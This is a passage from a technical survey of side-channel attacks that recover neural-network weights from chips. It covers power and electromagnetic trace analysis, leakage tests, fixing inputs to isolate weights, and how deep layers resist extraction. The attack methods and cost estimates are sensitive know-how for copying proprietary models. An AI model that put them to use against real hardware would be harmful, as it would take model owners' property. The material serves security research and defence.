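The attack used 4,000 different inputs and recorded 500 traces of each, 2 million in total. Averaging the traces for each input left 4,000 for CPA. The attack targeted three matrices in the model's first layer, which produce the queries, keys and values that the model uses to relate the words in a text to one another.

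On this card, each result the attack targets is a sum of eight products. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in each matrix and was looking for the eighth. They also restricted the search to the limited range of weights in this layer, which left 5,106 candidates.

The correct weight ranked 0 in the query matrix, 4 in the key matrix and 11 in the value matrix. Rank 0 means no wrong candidate scored higher, so the attack identified one weight out of three. To include the correct weight for the other two, the attacker would need a shortlist of at least 5 candidates for the key matrix and 12 for the value matrix.

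By the estimate above, using a different input for each of the 2 million traces would have been about as effective as averaging. Either way, the attack could detect a signal with a single-trace SNR of about 0.000014. Averaging reduced the computation. Testing 5,106 candidates takes about 20 million predictions with 4,000 averaged traces, compared with about 10 billion with 2 million separate inputs.

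At 25 cm and without the glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at the greater distance. The researchers say the long-distance attack proves that weights leak, but that exploiting the leakage is not yet practical.

An attacker who measures from a distance no longer has to touch the card, but still has to know exactly what enters the model and get it to process each of the 4,000 inputs 500 times. The researchers suggest that an attacker could steal fewer weights if the target is a public model adapted with LoRA, as many companies' models are. LoRA changes only a small share of the weights, so an attacker who has the public model needs only the changes.

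### Detecting leakage with a fixed input

Repeated inputs also help show whether a device leaks at all. The standard method is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which researchers at the company Cryptography Research presented at a workshop in 2011. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015) proposes it as an alternative to trying one attack after another, which takes skill and never covers every possible attack.

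In the most common version, the tester records one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which deals with protecting Google's Edge TPU chips, applies this version to neural networks. At each point in the traces, the tester compares the averages of the two groups using Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\mu_f - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N_f + \sigma_r^2/N_r}}$$

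Here $\mu$ is a group's average, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $N$ its number of traces. The subscripts $f$ and $r$ mark the fixed and random groups. Testers conventionally conclude that the device leaks if $t$ is above 4.5 or below −4.5. If the averages differ by 5 units and both groups have a standard deviation of 10, then 100 traces in each group give a $t$ of 3.5, and 200 traces in each give 5.

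In the test Goodwill and colleagues describe, a device fails only if $t$ crosses the threshold at the same point and in the same direction in two independent experiments. They also recommend alternating between the groups during recording, so that a gradual change in temperature doesn't look like leakage.

The test requires no leakage model or list of candidates, but it can't identify a weight. It may not even show that the weights leak. When a chip loads inputs from memory, it handles different data in the two groups before any multiplication, and this alone can push $t$ over the threshold.

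*Kraken* reports two versions of the test on the Llama model. The first compared fixed with random inputs and, with 50,000 traces, found clear differences throughout the recording. The second changed a single weight at random in one group of traces, kept it fixed in the other, and detected a difference using 300,000 traces. The second version is evidence that the weight itself affects the signal, but it requires the ability to rewrite the weights, so someone attacking a finished product would be limited to the first.

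### What a passed or failed test means

Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, examine an international standard that relies on TVLA to assess a large class of attacks on ciphers. They use a formula for the total number of traces in two equal groups:

$$N = \frac{4(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real leak. For a threshold of 4.5 and an 80% chance of detection, the formula gives about $114/d^2$ traces.

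For the earlier signal with $S = 0.0001$, the number of traces the test needs depends heavily on the choice of fixed input. If the fixed input's leakage is one standard deviation of the signal away from the average over random inputs, then $d$ is about 0.01 and the test needs 1.14 million traces. At two standard deviations, it needs about 285,000. If the fixed input's leakage equals the average, the test will never detect the signal, although CPA with varied inputs would need only 277,000 traces.

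A passed test therefore does not mean that a device is safe. *Rosita++* (2021), a work on removing leakage from cryptographic software, points out that the result applies only to the fixed inputs and the number of traces used. A failed test does not prove that an attack is practical either, because with enough traces even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2017) likewise argues against using TVLA alone to measure a device's security.

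### Comparing more than the averages

Welch's t-test can miss a leak that changes the spread of the measurements but not their average. If one group's measurements are evenly split between 9 and 11 and the other's between 6 and 14, both averages are 10 and $t$ is zero.

Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose using the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the entire distributions. The tester combines $n$ measurements from each group into a single list and sorts it from smallest to largest. If the groups have the same distribution, about half of the first $i$ measurements should come from each group, wherever in the list the tester stops counting. The test adds up the deviations from this expectation:

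$$A^2 = 4\sum_{i=1}^{2n-1}\frac{\left(M_i - \tfrac{i}{2}\right)^2}{i(2n-i)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the number of measurements from the first group among the first $i$ in the list. The denominator is smallest at the two ends of the list, so unusually low and high measurements carry extra weight. Mikulec and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 11.18 gives the same false-alarm probability at a single point, about 6.8 in a million, as the conventional threshold of 4.5 for $t$.

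They compared the tests on a microcontroller that computed one neuron of a handwritten-digit classifier and used shuffling as a defence. Only the first of the neuron's 784 inputs differed between the groups, and the rest kept the values of a single image. In two experiments they compared a fixed value with random ones, and in two others, two fixed values.

The Anderson–Darling statistic stayed above its threshold in all four experiments from about 20,000 traces per group onward. The t-test statistic generally stayed close to its threshold even at 25,000 traces, the most recorded. The Anderson–Darling test therefore gave a clear result with fewer traces, but we can't tell from these data how many the t-test would have needed for an equally clear result.

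The advantage probably depends on the type of leak. When the averages are equal and the noise is normally distributed, the number of traces needed to detect a small difference in spread grows as $1/S^2$, compared with $1/S$ for a difference in averages. For a signal as weak as the one in the earlier example, a test of spread alone would need billions of traces.

Whitnall and Oswald warn that the risk of false alarms accumulates when a tester checks many points, and Mikulec and colleagues checked 108,300 points in each trace. At a false-alarm rate of 6.8 in a million per point, chance alone would produce an average of 0.7 threshold crossings per experiment. In the experiment they show in detail, the Anderson–Darling statistic crossed its threshold at three points and the t-test at none. This result is suggestive, but a second independent experiment, as Goodwill and colleagues require, would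 make it more convincing.

Mikulec and colleagues checked the results differently, by using them to guide an attack. They took the two most prominent peaks from each test, multiplied the measurements at those two points and ran CPA on the products. With up to 50,000 traces, CPA ranked the correct exponent of the target weight first when it used the points from the Anderson–Darling test, but not when it used those from the t-test.

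For this attack, the researchers replaced the fixed input with a new random value in every trace, as CPA requires. The attack recovered only the exponent, which determines a weight's size to within a factor of two. They also assumed the attacker knew the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, and the candidates they tested in that range have only 14 different exponents.

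## Holding part of the input fixed to isolate one weight

CPA can recover weights one at a time only if the chip stores a number that depends on a single unknown weight. A simple processor meets this condition because it stores every partial sum. Faster hardware multiplies several pairs of numbers at once, adds the products internally and stores only the total. Each additional 8-bit weight in that total multiplies the number of combinations the attacker must test by 256.

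An attacker who can choose the inputs can get around this by varying only the input multiplied by the target weight and holding the others constant.

### Setting the other inputs to zero

The close-range attack in *Kraken* targeted the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. One instruction can add up 16 products of 8-bit numbers, so a stored result could depend on 16 weights, or 128 bits in total. For the small network in the experiment, the software loaded only four weights from each kernel at a time, which left 4.3 billion possible combinations. Horvath and colleagues had faced the same number on the general-purpose cores of this type of board.

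The researchers used the same solution, setting three of the four inputs to zero so that only 256 candidates remained. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer this way.

The researchers also suggest zeroing only two of the four inputs, which leaves 65,536 combinations to search and yields two weights per search. This may work better for the first weights in a kernel, because Yoshida and colleagues found that the first product alone tends to produce ambiguous correlations.

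Other hardware seems to require the same approach. Brosch and colleagues describe an attack by Gongye and colleagues (2024) that recovered kernel weights from a highly parallel accelerator only when the attacker set all inputs except one to zero. The attack also worked only for kernels with one input channel and one output channel.

Zeroing inputs mainly saves computation. The estimate below applies the formula for the number of traces to both versions of the attack and is not from a published study. To keep the total risk of error at 1%, an attacker needs a $z$ of about 3.95 with 255 wrong candidates and about 6.9 with 4.3 billion. The number of traces grows with $z^2$, so the joint search needs about three times as many. However, it uses the same traces for all four weights, whereas an attacker who zeroes inputs has to record a new set for each weight. The two attacks therefore need a similar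 total number of traces, but zeroing reduces the number of candidates to test from 4.3 billion to 1,024. In practice the joint search would probably do worse than estimated, because it includes many more near-identical candidates.

Horvath and colleagues suggested that an attacker could instead wait for the three zeros to occur by chance. With uniformly random 8-bit inputs, this happens once in about 16.8 million inferences, so waiting is realistic only where zeros are common, such as in pictures with a black background.

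### Holding the other inputs constant

Even an attacker who chooses the inputs can't always produce a zero. Image software often shifts and rescales pixel values before the first layer, so there may be no pixel value that becomes exactly zero. The complexity analysis in *Kraken* shows that any constant works in place of zero, but requires a larger search.

The analysis uses Llama 3.2 1B on the RTX 4090, where each instruction adds up eight products of 16-bit numbers and stores the total as a 32-bit floating-point number:

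$$s = w_8x_8 + \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_ix_i = w_8x_8 + s_2$$

Guessing all eight weights together would mean searching 8 × 16 = 128 bits. If the attacker varies $x_8$ and holds the other seven inputs constant, the sum $s_2$ is the same in every trace. The attacker doesn't know $s_2$, because it depends on seven unknown weights, but it is a single 32-bit number that the attacker can guess together with $w_8$.

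The 5,106 candidates for $w_8$ amount to about 12.3 bits, so the whole search covers about 44 bits, or 22 trillion pairs. (The paper puts the smallest weights in this layer at $10^{-10}$, a range that contains about 8,520 values of this format. The count of 5,106 fits a lower limit of $10^{-6}$. The difference is less than one bit.)

| Weights in the stored result | Other inputs | Bits to guess in one search | Candidates |
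|---|---|---|---|
| Four 8-bit weights | All vary | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| Four 8-bit weights | Two set to zero | 16 | 65,536 |
| Four 8-bit weights | Three set to zero | 8 | 256 |
| Eight 16-bit weights | All vary | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Eight 16-bit weights | Seven constant | 44 | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| Eight 16-bit weights | Seven set to zero | 12.3 | 5,106 |

When the attacker holds the other inputs constant, the size of the search does not depend on how many weights the result combines. If a chip leaked only the final total of 2,000 products, the 1,999 constant products would still add up to a single 32-bit number.

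The attacker has to account for the constant. Suppose the neuron with weights 3, 2 and 5 is again on a chip that stores only the total. The attacker holds the second and third inputs at 5 and 1, so that they always contribute 15, and sets the first input to 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The totals are 21, 24, 30, 36 and 42, which have 3, 2, 4, 2 and 3 bits set to 1. Predictions that use the correct weight of 3 but leave out the 15 have a correlation of only 0.60 with these bit counts, even without noise. Adding 15 to each product before counting the bits raises the correlation to 1. The constant matters because adding it causes carries, which flip different bits for different inputs.

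Nobody has to repeat the 44-bit search for every weight, although the analysis in *Kraken* assumes so. Once the attacker knows $w_8$ and $s_2$, they can vary $x_7$ and hold the first six inputs at their old values. If $c_7$ is the value at which they previously held $x_7$, the new total is

$$s = w_8x_8 + s_2 + w_7(x_7 - c_7)$$

Apart from small rounding errors, only $w_7$ is unknown, so 5,106 candidates are enough. The same applies to the remaining six weights. This shortcut requires an accurate value of $s_2$, which could be difficult to find because values that differ only in their last bits predict almost the same leakage.

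Even with the shortcut, testing 22 trillion pairs against 10,000 traces takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ predictions, or two and a half days at a trillion predictions per second. The researchers did not run this 44-bit search, but they consider it practical for attackers with adequate computing resources, since a LoRA adaptation changes few weights. That can still be a million weights, however, and at one search for every eight weights, recovering them would take almost 900 years on a machine of that speed. An attacker would have to divide the work among thousands of machines.

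### The same idea in attacks on AES

The analysis borrows from attacks on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher. One of the two precedents it cites is *Optimizations of Side-Channel Attack on AES MixColumns Using Chosen Input* (Vasselle and Wurcker, 2019). AES processes 16 bytes in a series of rounds. In each round it combines every byte with a key byte using the operation $\oplus$, replaces the result using a lookup table, and then mixes the bytes in groups of four. The mixing step, MixColumns, calculates each new byte from four old ones:

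$$v = 2u_0 \oplus 3u_1 \oplus u_2 \oplus u_3$$

The multiplications follow special rules that keep each result within one byte. Each $u$ depends on a different key byte, so $v$ depends on 32 unknown bits, as does a sum of four products with 8-bit weights.

Jaffe, in *A First-Order DPA Attack Against AES in Counter Mode*, worked out what happens if only $u_0$ varies. The other three terms then combine into an unknown constant $E$. In the next round, the cipher combines $v$ with a new key byte $k$:

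$$v \oplus k = 2u_0 \oplus (E \oplus k)$$

The attacker treats $E \oplus k$ as a single key byte and recovers it by testing 256 candidates. The recovered byte differs from the real key byte, but its error exactly cancels the error in the attacker's version of $v$. The attacker can therefore correctly calculate all the values that follow and continue into later rounds, where the constants eventually disappear.

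In AES, the constant adds nothing to what the attacker has to guess, because it merges with the next key byte. But in a neural network, the weight multiplies the varying input and the constant is added to the product, so the attacker has to guess both. The constant accounts for 32 of the 44 bits.

Jaffe's attack also shows that holding part of the input fixed doesn't always require choosing the inputs. Jaffe targeted a smart card that encrypted 65,536 consecutive numbers, starting from an unknown number. After working out part of the starting number, Jaffe kept only the 32,768 traces in which the first 14 of the 16 bytes stayed the same.

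Communication protocols often keep part of the input fixed. In *Side-Channel Attacks meet Secure Network Protocols*, Biryukov, Dinu and Le Corre (2017) examined how many bytes must vary for an attacker to recover the whole key. In IEEE 802.15.4, a wireless standard for small devices, an attacker can change up to 12 of the 16 bytes in the first block, and the rest are constant. They sorted all possible combinations of varying and constant bytes into 25 cases and tested attacks on each, using traces from a microcontroller. The attacker needs only some varying bytes with known values. If just one of the four bytes in a group varies, two of the bytes computed from that group can depend on it in the same way. The attacker then finds two key bytes but may not know the position of each.

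*Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis Against AES Inner Rounds* (Swaminathan, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2022) traces the method's limit round by round. Each further round adds another unknown 8-bit constant. By the fourth round the attacker has to guess 32 bits, and would have to fix all 16 bytes of the input to keep the constants from changing. That would leave no variation for CPA to correlate.

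Swaminathan and colleagues also report that Lu and colleagues, in a study of which AES rounds need protection, considered any search above 32 bits infeasible. The 44-bit search is about 5,000 times larger than that. Computers have become faster, but copying a network requires recovering thousands or millions of weights, compared with only 16 key bytes for AES.

### Products that leak side by side

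In other parallel hardware, several processing elements store their own results at the same time, and the attacker measures the sum of their signals. Each stored result can still depend on just one unknown weight, so the number of candidates doesn't grow. The neighbouring products only add noise. An attacker who chooses the inputs could remove that noise by holding the neighbours' inputs constant. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many weights they want to recover.

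The following comparison is a new calculation based on the earlier estimate, not a published result. Suppose $n$ elements each multiply their own weight by their own, independent input. Each contributes a signal with variance $s$, and all other noise has variance $e$. If every input varies, the SNR for one weight is $s/((n-1)s+e)$. With $k = 2z^2 \approx 28$, the attack needs about

$$N_{\text{all}} \approx k\left(n + \frac{e}{s}\right)$$

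traces. The attacker can use these traces for all $n$ weights, because each weight has its own list of inputs and therefore its own predictions.

If the attacker varies one input at a time, the neighbours contribute no noise, and one weight needs only $k(1 + e/s)$ traces. But in those traces the other weights' inputs never change, so the attacker has to start again for each weight:

$$N_{\text{one by one}} \approx nk\left(1 + \frac{e}{s}\right)$$

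| Elements ($n$) | Other noise ($e/s$) | All inputs vary: traces for all weights | One input varies: traces per weight | One input varies: traces for all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 27,900 | 27,700 | 222,000 |
| 64 | 100 | 4,540 | 2,790 | 179,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 27,900 | 304 | 304,000 |

With eight elements and a noisy measurement, freezing the neighbours reduces the traces per weight by less than 1%, and the whole attack takes eight times as many traces. With 1,000 elements and a clean measurement, it reduces the traces per weight by a factor of 92, but the whole attack still takes eleven times as many traces. Under this model, freezing never reduces the total, because it adds $k(n-1)e/s$ traces, which is at least zero. The attacker has to average out the random noise separately for each weight instead of once for all of them.

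Holding the neighbouring inputs fixed can still make sense for an attacker who wants only a few particular weights. It also helps an attacker who has few distinct input values, because averaging then can't remove the neighbours' signals.

Freezing the inputs of neighbouring elements is a mistake when those elements use the same weight with different inputs. In *Kraken*'s Jetson experiment, each instruction multiplied the same weights by 16 different rows of inputs. The researchers predicted the sum of the 16 leakages, so the neighbours' signals counted as part of the target's signal. With $e/s = 1{,}000$, the estimate is about 1,760 traces if all 16 rows vary independently and 27,700 if only one does.

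None of this applies when the products merge in one register, because the leakage from their sum can't be found by adding up the leakage from each product. The products 6, 10 and 5 from the example neuron each have two bits set to 1, for a total of six, but their sum, 21, has only three. The attacker can't predict one product's share of those three bits and treat the rest as independent noise, so they have to guess the other weights too or hold those weights' inputs constant.

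### Neurons that share an input

The calculation assumed that every element has its own input, but neurons in a fully connected layer share theirs, and accelerators often send one input to many elements at once. The attacker then can't hold the neighbours' input fixed while varying the target's, because they all receive the same value.

Brosch and colleagues studied this arrangement in simulations and on an FPGA. They found that the correlation of the correct candidate falls with the number of elements $n$ roughly as

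$$\rho(n) = a\,e^{-bn} + c$$

The constants depend on which step of the sum the attacker targets. For the eighth multiplication, the fitted values are $a = 0.482$, $b = 0.507$ and $c = 0.393$. The table compares this curve with $1/\sqrt{n}$, the correlation when the inputs are independent and there is no other noise.

| Elements | Independent inputs | Shared input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
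| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

The curve is unreliable for very small numbers of elements. For a single element it gives 0.68, although the simulated correlation is 1 by design. For large numbers of elements, the correlation keeps falling with independent inputs but levels off at 0.39 with a shared input.

The attack fails here, even though a higher correlation would normally help the attacker. In the simulations, wrong candidates overtook the correct one at about 10 elements for the first multiplication and about 15 for later ones. On the FPGA, with 100,000 traces, the attack stopped working at eight elements. Even with a single element, the correct pair of weights for the first two multiplications had a correlation of about 0.79, only slightly higher than the best wrong pair's correlation of about 0.77.

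A simple model can explain both the plateau and the failure. Suppose the leakages of any two elements have a correlation of $q$, because they process the same input. The correlation between one element and the sum of all $n$ is then

$$\rho(n) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)q}{n}}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt{q}$ instead of zero. A plateau of 0.39 corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.15. By the same reasoning, a wrong candidate whose predictions correlate on average at 0.21 with all the elements would tie with the correct one at 15 elements. With many elements, CPA stops finding the target's weight and instead finds the candidate that best matches the layer as a whole. Collecting more traces would only increase the statistical confidence in that wrong candidate.

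Brosch and colleagues express the limit as a minimum SNR, which they put at 0.045 in one place and about 0.02 in another. This threshold doesn't apply to independent inputs, for which an SNR of 0.02 would require about 1,400 traces. They agree that more measurements can compensate for noise from independent inputs, and they leave mixtures of shared and independent inputs to future research.

Their limit also applies only to the chip's overall power consumption or emissions. A more selective probe can separate weights that share an input, even when choosing the inputs can't. In the Jetson attack in *Kraken*, weights from eight kernels shared each input, yet the researchers recovered all of them. They placed a small probe over one part of the processor and combined the results of 16 different inputs, both of which favour the attacker.

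### Language models and the embedding layer

The 44-bit search seems designed for Llama, since it uses the arithmetic of that model on that graphics card. *Kraken* nevertheless concludes that chosen-input attacks will not work against language models, because their first layer is an embedding layer. The software splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the embedding layer looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding vector, for each one. After some rescaling, the model multiplies these vectors by its weights.

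Llama 3.2 1B has about 128,000 tokens, each represented by a vector of 2,048 numbers. An attacker who controls the text can choose among these vectors but can't change the numbers in them. To isolate one weight in a group of eight, the attacker would need several tokens whose vectors match in seven particular positions and differ in the eighth.

Such tokens almost certainly don't exist. Even if each position had only 100 possible values, all equally likely and independent, which is a generous assumption for the attacker, two random tokens would agree in seven positions with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁴. There are about 8 billion pairs of tokens, so the chance that even one pair matches for a given group of eight is less than 1 in 10,000. CPA would need at least three matching tokens to begin ranking candidates.

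The conclusion is therefore right for attacks that hold part of the input fixed, but too broad if "chosen-input" covers every attack in which the attacker selects the text. An attacker who chooses tokens can still supply thousands of different vectors, and can repeat the text to average the traces. If the embedding table is public, as it normally is for a public model adapted with LoRA, the attacker also knows every number in those vectors. If the whole model is secret, so is the table, and choosing the text doesn't reveal the values that enter the first multiplication.

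The attacker has no way to separate eight weights that the chip combines in one result. Even with only 5,106 candidates for each weight, a joint search would cover more than 2^98 combinations. The researchers see two alternatives. One is to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, but they don't know exactly how the hardware forms its partial sums and leave this to future work. The other is to force the unwanted part of the sum to a constant value by disturbing the chip, for example with a laser, but they doubt this would be practical.

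Models that also accept images may be easier to attack. They typically cut a picture into small squares and multiply the pixel values in each square by a matrix of weights. Pixels don't pass through a lookup table, so an attacker who controls their exact values could hold most of a square constant and vary one value, as in the first layer of an image classifier. Resizing or compressing the picture before the model processes it could prevent this.

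That would expose the first layer of the part that processes images. The language part receives the output of many further calculations, so the attacker can no longer set its inputs directly. They might be able to search for pictures that keep seven of those numbers constant while the eighth varies, because a picture has many thousands of adjustable values and the numbers have limited precision. But they would first need to know all the image part's weights to calculate what each picture produces. *Kraken* doesn't test this, because the only language model it covers, Llama 3.2 1B, accepts only text.

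## Which inputs keep values varying in the deeper layers

An attacker who sets the inputs of the first layer cannot set the inputs of the second, because those are the first layer's outputs, each of which depends on many pixels and many weights. As Fillo and colleagues point out, an attacker who hasn't recovered the earlier weights generally doesn't know these values. An attacker who has recovered those weights can calculate the values but can't make them vary, and CPA fails for any weight whose input is the same in every trace.

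The attacker's only influence on the deeper layers is therefore the choice of images or other data that enter the network.

### How the variation disappears

According to the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), ReLU sets a substantial portion of the neuron outputs in image networks to zero. Some neurons "die" during training and output zero for every input. A weight that multiplies such an output never changes the sum, so CPA cannot recover the weight.

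Zero activations tend to become more common in deeper layers. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) reports this for several image classifiers. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021) reports that in ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, with 20% of its weights removed, 29%, 49%, 62% and 66% of activations were zero at four successive depths. With Swish, a smoother activation function, the share stayed below 1% throughout, so the effect depends on the network's design.

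An activation that is zero for two thirds of all images still varies among the rest. But a more basic reason classifiers lose variation is that a network that gives the same answer for every picture of a cat has to discard whatever distinguishes one cat from another. According to *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the first layers spread the images out, which makes the classes easier to separate. The later layers then make images of the same class more and more alike while moving the classes further apart. The proof covers simplified networks without activation functions, but experiments with ordinary networks showed a similar pattern.

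Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that when training continues long enough, the last-layer activations for images of one class become almost identical. If they were identical, a network with ten classes would produce at most ten distinct values for each of these activations, however many images the attacker used. The result concerns variation within a class, so an attacker can preserve some variation by using images from all the classes.

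### Natural images against random noise

Qaiss and colleagues used a simulation to study the effect of the inputs. Their main target was an existing network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The network has six convolutional and two fully connected layers with about 550,000 weights, uses 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, and classifies 84.45% of the test images correctly.

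The simulated attacker has an unrealistic advantage. Each trace contains the noise-free Hamming weight or Hamming distance for every partial sum, and the attacker knows which number belongs to which weight. Any failure must therefore come from the network's arithmetic or from the leakage model. The attack recovers the weights one after another, so a mistake in one weight can cause mistakes in later ones.

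The researchers compared five sets of inputs, with 10,000 traces for each:

- random inputs, with every pixel value drawn uniformly from −1 to 1
- images from CIFAR-10
- images from CIFAR-5M, a set of five million made to resemble CIFAR-10
- CIFAR-5M images on which the network is at least 99% accurate
- CIFAR-5M images on which it is at most 13% accurate

Random inputs gave the highest share of wrong weights in every layer except the second, and the gap widened considerably with depth. The four sets of natural images performed about equally well in the early layers. From the fifth layer onwards, the set of images that the network usually misclassified did worse than the other three.

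Qaiss and colleagues suggest that natural images produce more varied outputs in the deeper layers than noise images do. One plausible reason is that deep layers respond to patterns that cover large parts of the picture, and noise images look much the same at that scale even though every pixel differs. If each of 1,024 pixels has a random brightness between −1 and 1, the average brightness of the picture has a standard deviation of only 0.018. Photographs vary much more in average brightness, from night scenes to snowfields.

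Most experiments on weight recovery have used random inputs, which work well for the first layer but appear to be a poor choice for copying a complete network. An attacker who only observes a product in normal use could even have better inputs than a researcher who uses random ones, provided the product captures a wide variety of scenes. The simulation did not include a set of natural images as narrow as those from a security camera that watches one corridor.

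The researchers also tested whether a network with random weights, like the one Horvath and colleagues attacked on the Jetson Nano, behaves like a trained one. With weights drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, the values grew from layer to layer until they exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can store. With the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common neural network library, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the values stopped varying, and every weight the attack returned from the fourth or fifth layer onwards was wrong. The attack got much further into the trained network, even with random inputs.

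### The cost of an equally accurate copy

Qaiss and colleagues then measured how many noise-free traces an attacker needs to build a copy that classifies images as accurately as the original. They included two larger networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and the cipher AES for comparison. The figures are for natural images and the Hamming-distance model.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
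|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 (first round only) | 16 key bytes | – | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

A network's depth seems to affect how hard it is to copy much more than its size does. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, but ten times as many traces were not enough to copy it. The attempt took about 2,400 GPU hours, which the researchers value at more than $5,000.

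They conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. The evidence for that exact pattern is weak, because it comes from three networks of different designs, and the attack on the small network used a simpler method than the attacks on the other two. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had doubled with each layer after that, the eleventh would have taken 320,000, but 20,000 were enough to copy the whole network. Either the growth slows or the later layers tolerate larger errors.

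An incomplete copy can still be useful. When the attack reaches a layer it can't recover, the best candidate's lead over the others shrinks, so the attacker can tell where to stop. They can then keep the recovered layers and train the rest on their own images. In the experiments, recovering more layers reduced the number of images needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

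### Accurate copies with inexact weights

Recovering every weight exactly is far harder than matching the network's accuracy. For the small network, even 150,000 noise-free traces were not enough to recover every weight, although that is 30 times the number needed for an equally accurate copy. The first layer was easy to recover, but errors remained in several deeper layers.

Errors fell quickly in the third and fifth layers as Qaiss and colleagues added traces, but slowly in the second and fourth, so the difficulty did not increase steadily with depth. The third and fifth layers come directly after a pooling step, which keeps only the largest of four neighbouring values. Pooling probably makes the next layer less likely to receive one of ReLU's zeros, although the researchers do not test this explanation.

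The copy works despite its errors because later steps remove many of them. If the correct total is −4 and the copy's total is −3, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding has a similar effect within a sum. When the researchers changed one weight in a kernel of 576 by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the later partial sums were identical to the originals within a few steps.

This also rules out Yoshida and colleagues' method of correcting mistakes, which used the later steps to choose between candidates for the first weight. That method works when an early error changes the later sums, as it did with their 8-bit integers. In the floating-point network, small errors usually disappear before they can be detected.

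A wrong sign is more serious. If all the inputs to a neuron are positive or zero, as they are directly after ReLU, reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of every non-zero partial sum. In floating point, this changes only the sign bit, so the Hamming weight shifts by the same one bit in every trace where the sum has the same sign. Constant shifts don't affect the correlations in CPA, so it can't distinguish the two versions. The Hamming-distance model has the same problem, because the sign bit changes in both the old and the new sum.

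Inputs of zero break the symmetry only slightly. In a test with thousands of added zeros, the predictions for a weight and for its negative still had a correlation above 0.998. By the earlier formula for similar candidates, a correlation this high would multiply the number of traces a noisy attack needs by at least 500.

The small network's copy matched the original at 5,000 traces but lost accuracy at 6,000 and 7,000 because weights in the last layer had the wrong sign. The researchers corrected this with a few labelled images per class. If the copy consistently gets one class wrong, the attacker reverses the signs of the weights that calculate that class's score. In the larger networks, the problem affects all the deeper layers, and a wrong sign shows up as unusually low correlations in the next layer.

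### When two weights give the same sum

Most of the remaining errors in the small network come from rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number has ten bits for its fraction, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 0.5 and 1 the gap is 0.00048828125, and between 8 and 16 it is 0.0078125.

Suppose the correct weight is 0.5. The next larger candidate is 0.50048828125, and the input is 1, so each product equals its weight.

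| Partial sum before the addition | New sum with 0.5 | New sum with 0.50048828125 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75048828125 |

In the first row, the exact result for the second candidate would be 10.50048828125, which the format rounds to 10.5. The two candidates collide, meaning that they leave the same number in the register and so produce the same leakage. All 25 candidates from 0.49609375 to 0.50390625 give 10.5. Repeating this input would not help, because rounding removes the difference before the chip stores the result.

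In the second row, the sum is small enough for the format to preserve the difference. The two results differ in their last bit, so the attacker can tell the candidates apart using a trace in which the earlier products add up to 0.25. The attacker needs inputs that occasionally produce such sums, which is another reason varied data help.

Qaiss and colleagues measured how often the correct weight collides with one of its immediate neighbours. For the first weight in a kernel, where the sum starts from zero, this happened for about 25% of the inputs, because multiplication also rounds its results. The rate was about 50% for the second weight and approached 100% for later ones. Partial sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, and the gaps between representable numbers grow with them. A product smaller than about a thousandth of the sum may have no effect.

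Collisions also explain much of the advantage of the Hamming distance. Two different sums can have the same Hamming weight, but the Hamming distance also depends on the previous sum, so it distinguishes more candidates. The attacker needed 5,000 traces to copy the small network with the Hamming-distance model, and 20,000 to make an equally accurate copy with the Hamming-weight model.

In AES, by contrast, changing one input bit of a lookup table changes several output bits on average. The predicted leakage therefore differs greatly even between neighbouring key candidates, which is why ten traces are enough.

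### Adding noise

The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ bits to the simulated traces. For comparison, the number of 1s in a uniformly random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of 2.

Extracting a functional copy of the small network took about 200,000 traces at $\sigma = 4$, 40 times as many as without noise. It took about 400,000 at $\sigma = 8$, and even 800,000 were not enough at $\sigma = 16$. Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but three noise levels are too few to establish that. The failure at $\sigma = 16$ is also compatible with the standard estimate for CPA, in which doubling $\sigma$ roughly quadruples the number of traces needed.

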